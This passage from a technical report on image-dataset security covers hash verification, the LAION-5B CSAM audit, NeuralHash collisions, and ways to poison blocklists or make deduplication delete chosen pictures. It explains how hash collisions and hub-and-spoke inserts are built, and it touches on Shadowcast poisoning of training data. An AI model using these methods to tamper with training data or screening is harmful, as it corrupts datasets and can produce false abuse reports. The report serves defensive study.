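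Most users of the newer lists rely on one program, img2dataset, which accounted for about three quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains. The researchers added an option to the program for verifying SHA-256 values. The *img2dataset* page on PyPI, the main public index of Python software, shows that this option is still off by default. The program computes and saves a SHA-256 value for every download, but doesn't check it until the user specifies the hash type and the column that holds the published hashes. The page recommends this check to users who want to be "extra safe", and warns that some of the rejected pictures are still good.

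The saved values are useful even without a published list. Two teams can compare theirs to see where they received different files, and a single team can check a new download against an earlier one.

img2dataset supports only cryptographic hashes, so checking COYO-700M's pHash values requires separate software. The user also has to compute the pHash before img2dataset changes the picture. By default, the program shrinks each picture to fit a 256-pixel square and fills the rest with white. A picture twice as wide as it is high becomes half white border, and its pHash will be very different from the published one. The program can instead save the files exactly as they arrived, which avoids this but takes more storage.

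Other download programs check only that a file is intact. *Theia* (2026) describes one that fetched 100,000 pictures from *Incidents1M*, a dataset of disaster photos that is also a list of addresses. It rejected incomplete files and error pages saved under an image's name, then tried another address for each failure. A substituted picture would pass both tests because it is a complete image file.

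A reviewer of the study by Carlini and colleagues objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is absent, and so reveals no new weakness. They replied that every large dataset of the past decade had lacked this protection, and that three more had appeared without hashes after they first published their findings. They also reported that LAION made its hashes optional because many users would rather have a more accurate model than a more secure one.

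### Archived copies

If the maintainer stores the pictures and distributes them with the captions, users no longer depend on the original sites. This also solves the problem of dead links, which are more common than the number of expired domains suggests. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports that 76.1% of the addresses tried from DataComp, a large 2023 list, still returned a file in April 2026. Only 39.6% of the addresses tried yielded a picture that was readable and large enough to use.

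Public archives can fill few of these gaps. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examined 2.7 million failed downloads from CommonPool, the collection DataComp's curated set was drawn from. In a random sample of 1,000 failures, the Wayback Machine, which keeps old copies of web pages, had a record for 21.3%. Many of the other pictures may still have been online, because some servers recognised the download program and blocked it.

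Copyright is the main obstacle to archiving images, so archived datasets often use pictures with permissive terms. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) stores its own copies because its builders consider all of the images public domain. CommonCatalog uses Creative Commons photos, which its builders can also store and distribute. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) notes that such photos rarely come with suitable captions, so the builders had to generate them. Privacy problems are harder to solve with a licence, because an archive keeps pictures of people after the original site has taken them down.

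Aubin and colleagues also include the image files in *MONET*, so dead addresses don't affect its users. But about 71 million of its 103.8 million pictures came from LAION-2B-en, COYO-700M and Conceptual 12M, which are lists of addresses. The archive contains whatever those addresses served on the day its builders downloaded the pictures. If a picture had already been replaced by then, every user gets the substitute, and checking it against a hash computed from the archived file won't reveal the substitution. The builders therefore need to check each picture against the source list's hash before archiving it.

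Stored images need protection too. *Trainwreck* (Zahálka, 2023) describes an attacker who breaks into an organisation's computers, changes its training images by at most 8 grey levels and puts them back. The number of images in each class stays the same, so counting them would not reveal the attack. Zahálka recommends keeping a redundant copy of the data and comparing hashes. SHA-256 works much better here than on the open web because nobody has a reason to re-compress archived files, so a mismatch means damage or tampering. The hashes have to be stored elsewhere, since an attacker who can replace the images may also be able to replace a list of hashes kept beside them.

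## Blocklists and the NeuralHash collisions

Screening a dataset against a blocklist of known unwanted pictures can catch only poisons that are already on the list. If the list holds perceptual hashes, the screening will also remove a poison's clean original. An attacker who gets a false entry onto the list can make dataset builders throw away innocent pictures.

### How screening works

Most experience with blocklists comes from child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Almost nobody may legally hold these pictures, so a few specialist organisations keep them and compute their fingerprints. These organisations include the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation.

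A builder can get a list of hashes from such an organisation and compare it with the hashes of the dataset. The builder can also send web addresses to a matching service, which downloads and fingerprints the pictures. Either way, the builder doesn't have to look at the pictures.

A list of perceptual hashes catches more copies than a list of cryptographic ones, but it is riskier to share. Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, trained a neural network to reconstruct faces from their hashes. Training took about 86 hours on a graphics card from 2015 and used only 1,000 celebrity photos. The reconstructions from aHash, PDQ, NeuralHash and PhotoDNA showed features such as hair colour and face shape. Hawkes and colleagues conclude that perceptual hashes need almost as much protection as the pictures themselves.

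### The Stanford audit of LAION-5B

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched for such material in LAION-5B, whose 5.8 billion web addresses and captions had supplied training data for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Thiel worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group. He described the procedure in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

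1. He selected the pictures that LAION's own classifier had rated most likely to be unsafe, and sent their addresses to Microsoft's PhotoDNA service.
2. The Canadian Centre checked the matches and rejected any false ones.
3. For each confirmed match, he used the embeddings supplied with the dataset to find pictures with similar content, and sent those to PhotoDNA too.
4. A classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, looked for abuse pictures that might not be on any list. The Canadian Centre checked its highest-scoring results.
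5. He compared the exact hashes in the dataset's metadata with NCMEC's list of cryptographic hashes.

Thiel couldn't send the whole dataset to PhotoDNA because the service accepted five requests a second by default, and at that rate the job would have taken about 37 years. Searching for similar pictures made the selection much more efficient. According to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*, 27 PhotoDNA matches in the first part of one LAION subset led to 2,773 search results.

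404 Media reported 3,226 suspected pictures, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008. These are minimum figures for the dataset as first compiled, because about 30% of the addresses that Thiel checked no longer worked and he had examined only the part of the dataset most likely to contain such pictures. He guessed that the true number might be two to five times what he had found.

Thiel also told Hendrix that LAION could have filtered out all the known material if it had worked with a child-safety organisation from the start. That is optimistic, because even a perceptual hash misses some cropped and heavily edited copies, but most of the pictures he found were already known, and a routine check would have removed many of them. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* recommends that future builders run such a check,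 using a tool such as PhotoDNA or working with an organisation such as NCMEC.

### What LAION removed

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. Unlike Thiel, it used no perceptual hashes for this. It compared lists of MD5 and SHA hashes with the image hashes it had computed in early 2023, and also checked one list of hashed web addresses. LAION reports these matches:

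| Source of the list | Hashes on the list | Matching links in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All three, counting each link once | About 16.2 million | 2,236 |

Thiel's short list produced more matches than the other two combined, presumably because it came from an audit of this dataset. The two large lists account for at most 1,147 of the 2,236 links that LAION removed, so without the audit, exact matching would have missed nearly half of them.

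LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the number of links to suspected CSAM known to its partners, and it is right that many of those links were probably dead by then. But the bound holds only for exact copies of listed files. If a website re-saves a listed picture, the MD5 value changes and LAION's comparison would miss that copy. The figure therefore can't refute Thiel's higher estimate.

Exact hashes had one practical advantage here because LAION had already stored them. It could screen pictures that were no longer online, without opening any suspected links. A builder who stores both an exact and a perceptual hash of each picture at download can later screen the dataset against either type of list.

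If LAION had removed only the 2,236 suspected links, anyone with the old dataset could have compared it with the new one to find the illegal pictures, as Thiel had warned in the interview. LAION therefore also removed about 65 million other entries, which it selected using its unsafe scores and a list of keywords. Only about one in 29,000 of the removed entries is on the list of suspected links, and people with older copies of the dataset can safely delete every entry that is missing from the new one.

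Publishing a list of known poisons would cause a milder form of the same problem, because other attackers could use the removed addresses to find working examples.

### Two later screenings

NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 pictures for training nudity detectors, had been available for download since 2019. In 2025, according to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, image matching and manual review found that nearly 680 of the pictures, about one in a thousand, were known or suspected by the organisation to be abuse images or other harmful images of minors. More than 250 academic works had cited or used the dataset, or used a classifier trained on it. The review searched only for abuse pictures the organisation already knew.

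Amazon's screening was far larger and produced mostly false matches. In a letter to US Senator Charles Grassley, Amazon (2026) said that in 2025 it had flagged 1,098,047 items in public web data, removed them before training its models and reported them to NCMEC. Human reviewers later checked the items and confirmed 4,376. The other 99.6% were false positives, and Amazon withdrew those reports.

A loose threshold caused the false matches. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn quotes an Amazon spokesperson as saying that the company deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything. NCMEC learned of the false matches only in January 2026. Until then, many people had taken Amazon's reports as evidence of a large volume of AI-generated abuse images, although Amazon said that none of the reports concerned AI-generated material.

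The matching tool was more accurate than its 99.6% share of false matches suggests. Amazon scanned billions of items, and if that means at least two billion, the tool wrongly flagged at most about 1 in 1,800. Most matches were false because the real material was so rare, at most about 1 item in 460,000. The same would happen with poisoned images, which are likely to be rare too.

Mistakenly removing one item in 1,800 does little harm to training, unless the removed items are mainly one kind of picture. Amazon does not say whether it put the wrongly removed items back. The burden fell on NCMEC, which received about a million useless reports. NDTV Profit's *Amazon Found High Volume Of Child Sex Abuse Material In AI* reports that other companies had together sent only "a handful". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon now has people check matches from the public web before it reports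 them.

A loose threshold can therefore be reasonable for excluding images from training but unreasonable for accusing someone. A builder who does both needs a stricter test for accusations.

### What a list of known poisons could do

Suppose a research group finds the fifty poisoned photos of Joe Biden from a Shadowcast attack and publishes their pHashes. Other dataset builders could then find the same photos in their own data, even if a website had since compressed them. This would be useful when poisoned photos circulate, for example because several datasets copy from one another.

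The list would not catch fifty new poisons made from different photos, because their hashes would be as far from the listed ones as those of any unrelated pictures. By Xu and colleagues' figures, an attacker could compute a new set in a little over an hour, so a list would always lag behind.

The blocklist would also flag the clean originals, because a poisoned copy usually has the same pHash as its original. If a news photo appears on a hundred websites and one copy is poisoned, the builder loses the clean copies along with the poisoned one. If the builder has already removed duplicates, the blocklist removes the only remaining copy, whether or not it is poisoned.

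A blocklist of perceptual hashes from poisoned images can also match the clean originals, because the hash is designed to ignore small changes like those the poison makes. CSAM blocklists don't have this problem, because every copy of a listed picture is unwanted.

A blocklist of the poisons' SHA-256 values would not flag their clean originals, but an attacker could evade it by re-saving the poisoned file. A list keeper can instead publish each poison's pHash with the SHA-256 value of its clean original, if there is one. The builder then treats a pHash match as suspect unless the file's SHA-256 value matches the original's. Re-compressed clean copies are still flagged, but the builder can replace them with the original.

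Thiel's third step suggests that a known poison could also be used to find others from the same attack. Shadowcast moves all fifty Biden photos towards photos of Donald Trump in a vision encoder's features. A builder who searched those features near one known poison should find many Trump photos, as well as other poisons, which can be recognised by captions that name Biden. The search would work only with an encoder similar to the attacker's, and nobody seems to have tried it.

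### The NeuralHash episode

In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to check photos for known CSAM as people uploaded them to iCloud. The user's device would compute a NeuralHash for each photo and compare it with an encrypted list. The comparison would use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that would hide the list from the user and prevent Apple from seeing photos that didn't match.

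Apple's operating systems already contained an early version of NeuralHash. About two weeks after the announcement, a developer extracted the network and published instructions for running it. Within a day, another researcher made a collision between a photo of a dog and a grey, noisy picture that showed nothing recognisable. Others soon made colliding pairs in which both pictures looked ordinary.

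Brad Dwyer of Roboflow, a computer-vision company, then found natural collisions. He computed the NeuralHashes of the roughly 1.4 million pictures in ImageNet, a standard research dataset, and found two pairs of different pictures with identical hashes, out of about a trillion possible pairs. If the 96 bits of a NeuralHash were independent coin tosses, the expected number of collisions would be about $10^{-17}$, so the bits are far from independent. Still, a collision rate of two in a trillion would do little harm to a deduplicated dataset.

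Apple replied that the extracted version was not the final one and that a NeuralHash match was only the first of several checks:

- **A match threshold.** Apple would learn nothing about the matching photos until an account had about 30 of them.
- **A second hash.** Apple's servers would then check the photos with a different perceptual hash, which the company kept private. Its stated purpose was to reject pictures that someone had altered to match under NeuralHash.
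- **Human review.** A person would look at reduced versions of the photos before Apple reported anyone.

The threshold of 30 matches works well against accidental matches. Apple reported three false matches in a test of 100 million photos. At that rate, 10,000 photos would produce an average of 0.0003 false matches, and 30 would be practically impossible unless many of the photos were nearly identical. The threshold is much weaker against a deliberate attack, because someone who can make one matching picture can make 30 and send them all to the same person.

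Critics also doubted the other two safeguards. Outsiders couldn't test the second hash because Apple kept it private. If an attacker altered legal pornography to match a listed hash, a reviewer looking at a small, degraded copy might mistake it for abuse material.

The objection that did most to end the plan was that the list could be misused. According to Hawkes and colleagues, privacy groups feared that Apple or NCMEC, if compromised or pressured by a government, could add hashes of any picture. Apple had promised to use only hashes supplied by at least two child-safety organisations under different governments, but users could not inspect the pictures behind them. Hawkes and colleagues also cite research showing that a scanning system could hide a second purpose, such as recognising faces.

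Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. In August 2023, it explained that it could not have built the system without "imperiling the security and privacy of our users". The constructed collisions had damaged confidence in NeuralHash, but they don't appear to have been the decisive reason.

### How a constructed collision works

The attacker has a starting picture $x$ and wants it to have the same hash as a target picture $y$. The aim is to find a change $r$ that makes the hashes equal while altering the starting picture as little as possible. In simplified form, the attacker looks for

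$$\min_r \; d\big(h(x+r),\,h(y)\big) + c\,\lVert r \rVert$$

where $h$ is the hash, $d$ the distance between two hashes, and $c$ sets how heavily the search penalises visible change. Shadowcast's search has a similar form, but it brings features closer together instead of hashes.

Knowing how the hash is calculated helps an attacker measure progress. Most small changes to a picture flip no bits, so an attacker who sees only the bits can't tell whether a change helped. An attacker with the full calculation can see the numbers just before the program turns them into bits. If a coefficient is 18 and needs to fall below 11 to flip its bit, a change that lowers it to 17 is progress, even though the bit is still 1. The attacker can also compute how each pixel affects that number and adjust all the pixels together.

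Keeping the hash calculation secret slows an attack but does not prevent it. Hawkes and colleagues list an attack by Bhatia and Meng that worked on NeuralHash without access to the network's internals. The secret can also leak, as PhotoDNA's did, and attacks on PhotoDNA soon followed.

A collision is harder to make than an evasion. An attacker who wants to evade a match can flip whichever bits are easiest. To match a particular target, the attacker must set every bit to the right value, or nearly every bit if the program allows some distance. For pHash, two unrelated pictures differ in about 32 of 64 bits, and some of those bits will be hard to flip because their coefficients are far from the median.

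The eight invented coefficients from earlier sections (310, −42, 18, 95, −7, −120, 33 and 4) illustrate the difficulty. Suppose the target's hash requires −42 to be above the median and 95 below it. To change places, the two must move by a combined 137, or about 69 each. If an attacker changes no pixel by more than 8 grey levels and divides the effect equally among 32 coefficients, each can move by at most about 45. An attacker can move the coefficients for difficult bits further and those for easy bits less, but collisions with pHash will often need larger pixel changes than a typical poison does.

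### What the experiments found

Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer tested attackers who knew exactly how the hash worked. For each setting, they tried 1,000 pairs of pictures from different categories and 1,000 from the same category, and counted an attack as successful only if the two hashes were identical. The table gives their results for 256-bit hashes. They built the last four hash types in the table from neural networks trained to classify pictures.

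| Hash | Attempts that produced an identical hash |
|---|---|
| aHash | 100% |
| dHash | 97.0% |
| pHash | 97.3% |
| AlexNet | 94.1% |
| ResNet, three sizes | 100% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 95.7% |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 100% |

Almost none of these matches can be accidents. Chance collisions occurred for at most 0.2% of pictures with any of these hashes.

Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer describe the changes as minuscule, but judging by their measurements, a careful viewer would probably notice something in many of the pictures. The structural similarity index, which is 1 for two identical pictures, averaged 0.76 for aHash and between 0.61 and 0.66 for the neural networks. They had set the penalty on visible change to favour successful collisions, so an attacker who needed cleaner pictures would presumably succeed less often.

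The next test was whether a collision made for one hash also works on another. The hand-designed hashes aHash, dHash and pHash turned out to share a weak point, because they all begin by shrinking the picture in a similar way. If two pictures look the same after shrinking, every later step gives the same result for both. An attacker who targets the shrinking step therefore doesn't need to know which of the three hashes the builder uses.

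Collisions also transferred well between neural hashes built on similar networks. Attacks on an early layer transferred best, but they tended to turn the starting image into a visible copy of the target, which a collision attack is meant to avoid. Transfer was very low between hand-designed and neural hashes.

This result supports Apple's idea of a second hash, if the second hash is of a different kind. Two neural hashes built on similar networks would offer much less protection. The result is limited because none of the networks tested was a copy-detection embedding such as SSCD, and because an attacker who knows both hashes can search for a picture that matches both. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer recommend combining a hand-designed hash with a neural one, which they consider more practical than relying on secrecy.

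Later work extended collisions to the hashes that companies use or planned to use. Struppek and colleagues, in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, forced collisions in NeuralHash. They also found that a classifier could identify a picture's category from its hash, with up to 52% accuracy. Prokos and colleagues (2023) constructed collisions for both PDQ and PhotoDNA. None of the main hashes used against abuse material can therefore be assumed to resist a deliberate match, including PhotoDNA, whose design Microsoft never published.

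### False entries and false matches in a dataset

A false entry on the blocklist does more damage to a dataset than a false match in the crawl. The false entry removes every copy of an innocent picture from every dataset that uses the list, while a false match removes only the picture that the attacker supplied.

| Route | Who could use it | Is a constructed collision needed? | What the dataset loses |
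|---|---|---|---|
| Report the hash of an innocent picture to a list that accepts hashes without seeing the pictures | Anyone who can submit a report | No | Every copy of that picture |
| Alter an unwanted picture to match an innocent one, and let reviewers list it | Anyone whose picture reaches the reviewers | Yes | Every copy of the innocent picture |
| Add a hash to the list directly | An insider, or someone who can pressure the list keeper | No | Whatever pictures they choose |
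| Publish a harmless picture that matches a listed hash | Anyone with a website or an expired domain | Yes, and the attacker must know or guess a listed hash | That picture, and possibly others from the same site |

Take It Down, an NCMEC service, shows how the first route could arise. People use it to report intimate pictures taken of them when they were under 18. To protect them, the service computes a PDQ hash on their own device, and the picture never leaves it. Hawkes and colleagues report that the service received 89,000 hashes in 2023. Nobody at NCMEC can tell from a hash whether the picture is intimate or a company's logo. Keeping the pictures private is worth this limitation for the people the service protects, and the partners that Hawkes and colleagues name are social media and adult video sites, not dataset builders. But a list of pictures that people want kept out of AI training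 could work the same way, and its operators would also be unable to check what had been submitted.

Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer considered the second route. The reviewers add a picture that belongs on the list, without knowing that its hash also matches, for example, a politician's official portrait. The screening program then removes every copy of the portrait it finds.

One false entry would usually remove very little from a dataset of 100 million pictures. The loss matters if the picture is important to someone, or if many pictures share its hash. Ideal pictures of horizontal stripes, for example, share at most 128 pHashes (see the section on deduplication), so listing one of those hashes could remove many striped pictures. A builder can catch this by counting how many pictures each list entry matches. The 16.2 million hashes in LAION's screening matched only 2,236 links, so a single entry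 that matches thousands of pictures is worth checking before the builder deletes anything.

The fourth route is of little use to an attacker unless a match has further consequences. If the builder drops a whole website after a few matches, someone who can post pictures there can get the site excluded. If the builder reports each match automatically, as Amazon did, an attacker could also generate false reports about the site's owner.

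None of these attacks appears to have been reported against a real training set. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer's corrupted list was an experiment, and the accounts of the LAION-5B, NudeNet and Amazon screenings mention no constructed collisions. Amazon attributes its million false matches to its own threshold. The lack of reports is weak evidence that no attack has happened, because builders who delete matches without looking at them would not notice one.

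### Apple's safeguards in a dataset pipeline

A builder can adapt Apple's threshold of 30 matches to decisions about a whole website, by requiring many matches, preferably against different list entries, before excluding everything from it. Applying the threshold to individual pictures would be absurd, because the builder would keep an abuse picture until 30 copies had turned up.

The second hash carries over best. The builder screens every picture with a fast hash such as PDQ, then computes an embedding such as SSCD only for those that match. If PDQ matches 10,000 of 100 million pictures, the second check adds almost no computation. PDQ would match the politician's portrait to the altered picture on the list, but SSCD would probably reject the match because the two look nothing alike.

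Checking matches with a second hash requires the list keeper to supply one computed from each listed picture, which a service that receives only PDQ hashes from its users can't do. A second hash also doesn't help when the list contains a known poison and the dataset contains its clean original, because the two look alike and both hashes will usually match.

People can easily review logos, copyrighted photos or suspected poisons, although a reviewer shown a subtle poison on its own would probably notice nothing wrong. For suspected CSAM, the builder has to rely on an organisation that is legally allowed to view the images. A loose threshold also makes review slow. At ten seconds per item, one person would need about 3,000 hours to review Amazon's 1.1 million matches.

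Apple's rule that two organisations must supply a hash would protect a dataset against one corrupt or careless list keeper, but it would miss many suspected links. The three lists that LAION used produced 2,861 matches covering 2,236 different links, so at most 625 links were on more than one list. A two-list rule would therefore have left at least 1,611 suspected links in the dataset. That is clearly the wrong choice for abuse material, since wrongly removing a harmless picture does so little harm. Requiring a second independent report is more reasonable for a list of suspected poisons, where each entry may also delete a clean original.

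## Making deduplication delete chosen images

Whether deduplication keeps a picture depends on which other pictures are in the dataset, so someone who can add pictures can affect whether other people's are kept. Suppose a museum's photo is the only picture of a certain vase in a dataset. It has no duplicates, so it is kept under any rule for choosing which duplicates to keep. If a stranger adds a copy, deduplication may delete the museum's photo and keep the copy, or delete both.

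Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues exploited this dependency in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) to find out which pictures were in a model's training data. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that uses it to delete pictures on purpose, but much of their method would also work for that.

### The hub-and-spoke construction

The attacker chooses a target picture (the hub) and inserts several altered versions of it (the spokes). Each spoke is a near-duplicate of the hub, but no two spokes are near-duplicates of each other.

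Suppose the builder compares embeddings by cosine similarity, and that each embedding has length 1, so the similarity of two pictures is the sum of the products of their entries. By rotating the coordinates, the attacker can write the hub's embedding as $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$. Each spoke then gets the embedding

$$e_i = (\alpha, 0, \dots, 0, \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}, 0, \dots, 0)$$

where the second non-zero entry is in a different position for each spoke. The squares of the entries add up to 1, so each spoke also has length 1. Its similarity to the hub is $1 \times \alpha = \alpha$. Two spokes overlap only in their first entry, so their similarity is $\alpha \times \alpha = \alpha^2$.

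With $\alpha = 0.9$, two spokes could be (0.9, 0.436, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.436). Each has a similarity of 0.9 to the hub at (1, 0, 0), but their similarity to each other is only 0.81. A program with a threshold of 0.9 matches both to the hub but not to each other. An embedding of $d$ numbers has room for $d-1$ such spokes, or 511 for SSCD.

The attacker still needs pictures with these embeddings. Debenedetti and colleagues found them by adjusting pixels in 1,000 small steps, much as Shadowcast does.

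Perceptual hashes allow a similar construction if the threshold is above 0. With a threshold of 6 bits, an attacker could make each spoke's hash differ from the hub's in 6 bits that no other spoke changes, which would put any two spokes 12 bits apart. A 64-bit pHash has room for ten such spokes. With a threshold of 0, the construction is impossible because any two images that match the hub's hash also match each other.

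### What the experiment measured

The experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photos, and imagededup, a popular open-source library. By default, the library matches pictures whose embeddings have a similarity of at least 0.9. Debenedetti and colleagues picked 250 targets at random and made between 1 and 8 copies or near-duplicates of each. They added these to a random half of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, so each target had an even chance of being present.

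The attack gave all the inserted pictures the same wrong label, such as "truck" if the target was a photo of a frog. A small checkerboard in the corner of each near-duplicate helped the model memorise it. After deduplication and training, the attacker showed the inserted pictures to the model. If it confidently answered "truck", they had survived, which suggested that the target was absent. If it didn't, deduplication had probably removed them because they matched the target.

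The table below gives true-positive rates, the share of targets in the training data that the attack correctly identified as present. The false-positive rate was 0.01%, or one false alarm for every 10,000 images that were not in the training data. The first row is for Truth Serum, an earlier attack that also inserts mislabelled copies.

| Deduplication | Inserted pictures per target | True-positive rate |
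|---|---|---|
| None (Truth Serum) | 8 | 6.3% |
| Delete all | 1 | 98.0% |
| Exact matches, keep one | 1 | 40.9% |
| Near-duplicates, keep one | 8 | 90.4% |

If the attacker inserts one image and deduplication keeps one image from each duplicate pair, the inserted copy survives about half the time even when the target is present, and in those cases the attack misses the target. If the attacker inserts eight spokes instead, deduplication removes most or all of them when the target is present, which is much easier to detect.

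The attacker needs only a rough idea of the threshold. Spokes made for a threshold of 0.9 should work for any actual threshold above 0.81 and up to 0.9. When the attacker's guess was off by up to 2%, an average of six spokes survived if the target was absent, and only one picture survived if it was present.

The researchers also tested differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one record can affect the model. Its budget $\varepsilon$ means that adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about $e^\varepsilon$. They inserted 256 near-duplicates of one target image, then deduplicated and trained with and without the target. When the training method guaranteed a budget of 1, the measured budget of the whole system was at least 7.5, which raises the factor from about 2.7 to at least 1,800. The guarantee covered a change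 of one image in the deduplicated data, but adding or removing the target in the original data changed whether deduplication kept the 256 near-duplicates.

These experiments measured privacy leakage. An attack succeeded if the attacker learned whether the target was in the training data, and removing the target from that data was only a side effect. The experiments did not test whether a model performed worse without its targets.

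### The odds of losing the target

The same dependency determines how easily an attacker could delete a picture. If the builder deletes every picture in a duplicate group, one matching insert is enough. If the builder keeps one picture at random from a linked group containing the target and $k$ inserts, the target survives with probability

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

With eight inserts, that is one time in nine. The table assumes that every insert matches the target.

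| Keep rule | Target survives one insert | Target survives eight inserts |
|---|---|---|
| Delete all | Never | Never |
| Keep one at random | 1 time in 2 | 1 time in 9 |
| Keep the highest resolution | Only if the insert is not larger | Only if none is larger |
| Keep the first record | Only if listed before the insert | Only if listed before all eight |
| Keep the most trusted source | Always, if its source outranks the insert's | Always, if its source outranks all the inserts' |

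Aubin and colleagues used the rule in the third row for *MONET*, so an attacker could displace a target with one enlarged copy. Keeping a random copy instead makes the attack harder, but only by multiplying the number of images the attacker must insert. Giving each of 1,000 pictures a 90% chance of deletion would take 9,000 inserts instead of 1,000.

Under a keep-one rule, the number of inserts that survive depends on how the program forms groups. If it links all nine pictures before choosing, it keeps one. Another program might go through the records in order and discard each picture that matches one already kept. If the order is random, the target still survives one time in nine, when it comes before all the spokes. Otherwise, the program discards the target for matching an earlier spoke and keeps all eight spokes, since they don't match one another.

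An attacker who only wants to delete the target often doesn't need spokes. When the program links everything into one group, eight plain copies leave the target the same one-in-nine chance of being kept. They also match the target at any threshold, so the attacker doesn't have to guess the threshold. Spokes help if the builder deduplicates each source separately before merging them. Plain copies in the attacker's source would then be reduced to one, which leaves the target an even chance, while spokes that don't match each other under the builder's method would all remain.

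Some procedures can delete every copy of a picture. *Double Trouble?* (2024), which deduplicates face datasets, compares each picture filed under more than one person with those people's other pictures, leaving out any that have duplicates. If the picture matches none of the people, the procedure excludes it. An attacker might exploit this by filing copies of all of one person's photos under another name, which would leave none of the originals available for comparison.

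Deletion is most serious for subjects with few pictures, such as a little-known person or a rare species, because a few dozen inserted images could remove most of those pictures. The builder might not notice, because deduplication removes many pictures even without an attacker. For example, *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) applied imagededup to CIFAR-10 with a threshold of 0.85 and removed 5,275 of the 50,000 training pictures.

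### One insert that removes several pictures

An attacker can also reverse the construction by inserting the hub and using existing pictures as the spokes. *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf, 2024) describes a dataset whose pictures are all just too far apart to match each other, but within matching distance of one point in the middle. Deduplication leaves this dataset unchanged, but if someone adds a picture at the middle point, deduplication removes every other picture.

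Hu and colleagues consider such datasets pathological and usually of no practical interest. That is reasonable for a dataset nobody has tampered with, but an attacker can look for pictures that already lie close enough together and make a hub to fit between them. If each pair of $n$ pictures has similarity $s$, the point midway between them has a similarity to each of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)s}{n}}$$

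For two pictures and *MONET*'s threshold of 0.75, this works if $s$ is at least 0.125. The next table gives the similarity needed for larger groups.

| Pictures linked by one insert | Needed similarity, threshold 0.75 | Needed similarity, threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Very many | 0.56 | 0.81 |

Aubin and colleagues associate SSCD similarities below about 0.5 with distinct pictures. At their threshold, one inserted image could therefore link two or three plainly different pictures. The arithmetic shows only that a suitable embedding exists. The attacker would still have to make a picture with that embedding, which means constructing a collision with several pictures at once, and nobody appears to have tried this with SSCD.

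Hu and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. When a program keeps only the centre of each well-separated group, adding one record can change the decision to keep or delete for no more records than the largest group contains. This is another reason to cap group sizes, as Liu and colleagues did for false matches.

### Putting trusted sources first

A rule that keeps the copy from the most trusted source also protects against targeted deletion, because the number of copies an attacker inserts no longer matters. The museum's photo is kept whether anonymous websites host eight copies or eight thousand.

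Some dataset builders already rank sources, though for quality rather than security. In *Zyda*, Tokpanov, Millidge and colleagues (2024) merged seven text datasets, linked near-duplicate documents into groups, and kept the document from the highest-ranked dataset in each group. They ranked peS2o, a collection of scientific papers, just above a dataset from the preprint site arXiv, which contained many of the same papers in another format. After filtering and deduplication, 93% of peS2o's text remained, compared with 19% of the arXiv dataset's.

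Ranking sources by quality can be poor for security. Tokpanov and colleagues put StarCoder first because they expected it to have the best copies of code. But StarCoder comes from GitHub, where anyone can publish code, so an attacker's upload that got into it would outrank copies from every other source. To rank sources by trust, a builder has to consider how easily an outsider could have added something to each one.

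Source priority also has a gap when the program links groups before applying the rule. Suppose an attacker's insert matches two different museum photos. All three pictures end up in one group, and the builder keeps only one, so a trusted photo goes even though both outranked the insert. Working in this order closes the gap:

1. Deduplicate the trusted pictures among themselves.
2. Remove every untrusted picture that matches a trusted one.
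3. Deduplicate the remaining untrusted pictures.

No untrusted picture can then affect a trusted one, however well the attacker controls its fingerprint. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) uses a similar order for a different purpose. It uses pHash with a 2-bit threshold to compare a large pool of pictures with a fixed set of 1,024, and also removes duplicates within the pool by keeping the first occurrence.

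This order protects only the trusted pictures. Step 3 can still delete an untrusted picture because it matches another untrusted one. Step 2 also lets anyone who gets a picture into a trusted source remove matching pictures from all the others.

Few pictures in a web dataset may qualify as trusted. In *MONET*, the clearest candidates are the roughly 13.8 million synthetic pictures that Aubin and colleagues generated. Ranking these above real photographs would prevent outsiders from exploiting the ranking, but it would be an odd way to select for quality. It is more practical to give priority only to a small set of pictures that the builder especially wants to keep.

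Source labels can also count in a picture's favour. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) merges text datasets and treats a document's presence in several of them as evidence of its quality. This takes almost no extra computation, because deduplication has already found the matches. But presence in several datasets is weak evidence of trustworthiness, because the datasets draw on the same web content and one planted page could get into several of them.

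A builder can also hold back deletions that look suspicious, such as those in a group where one website supplies eight matches to a single picture. The imagededup library allows this because its function for finding files to remove returns a list and doesn't delete anything, according to the library's documentation (idealo's *finding duplicates*).

### Why builders should still deduplicate

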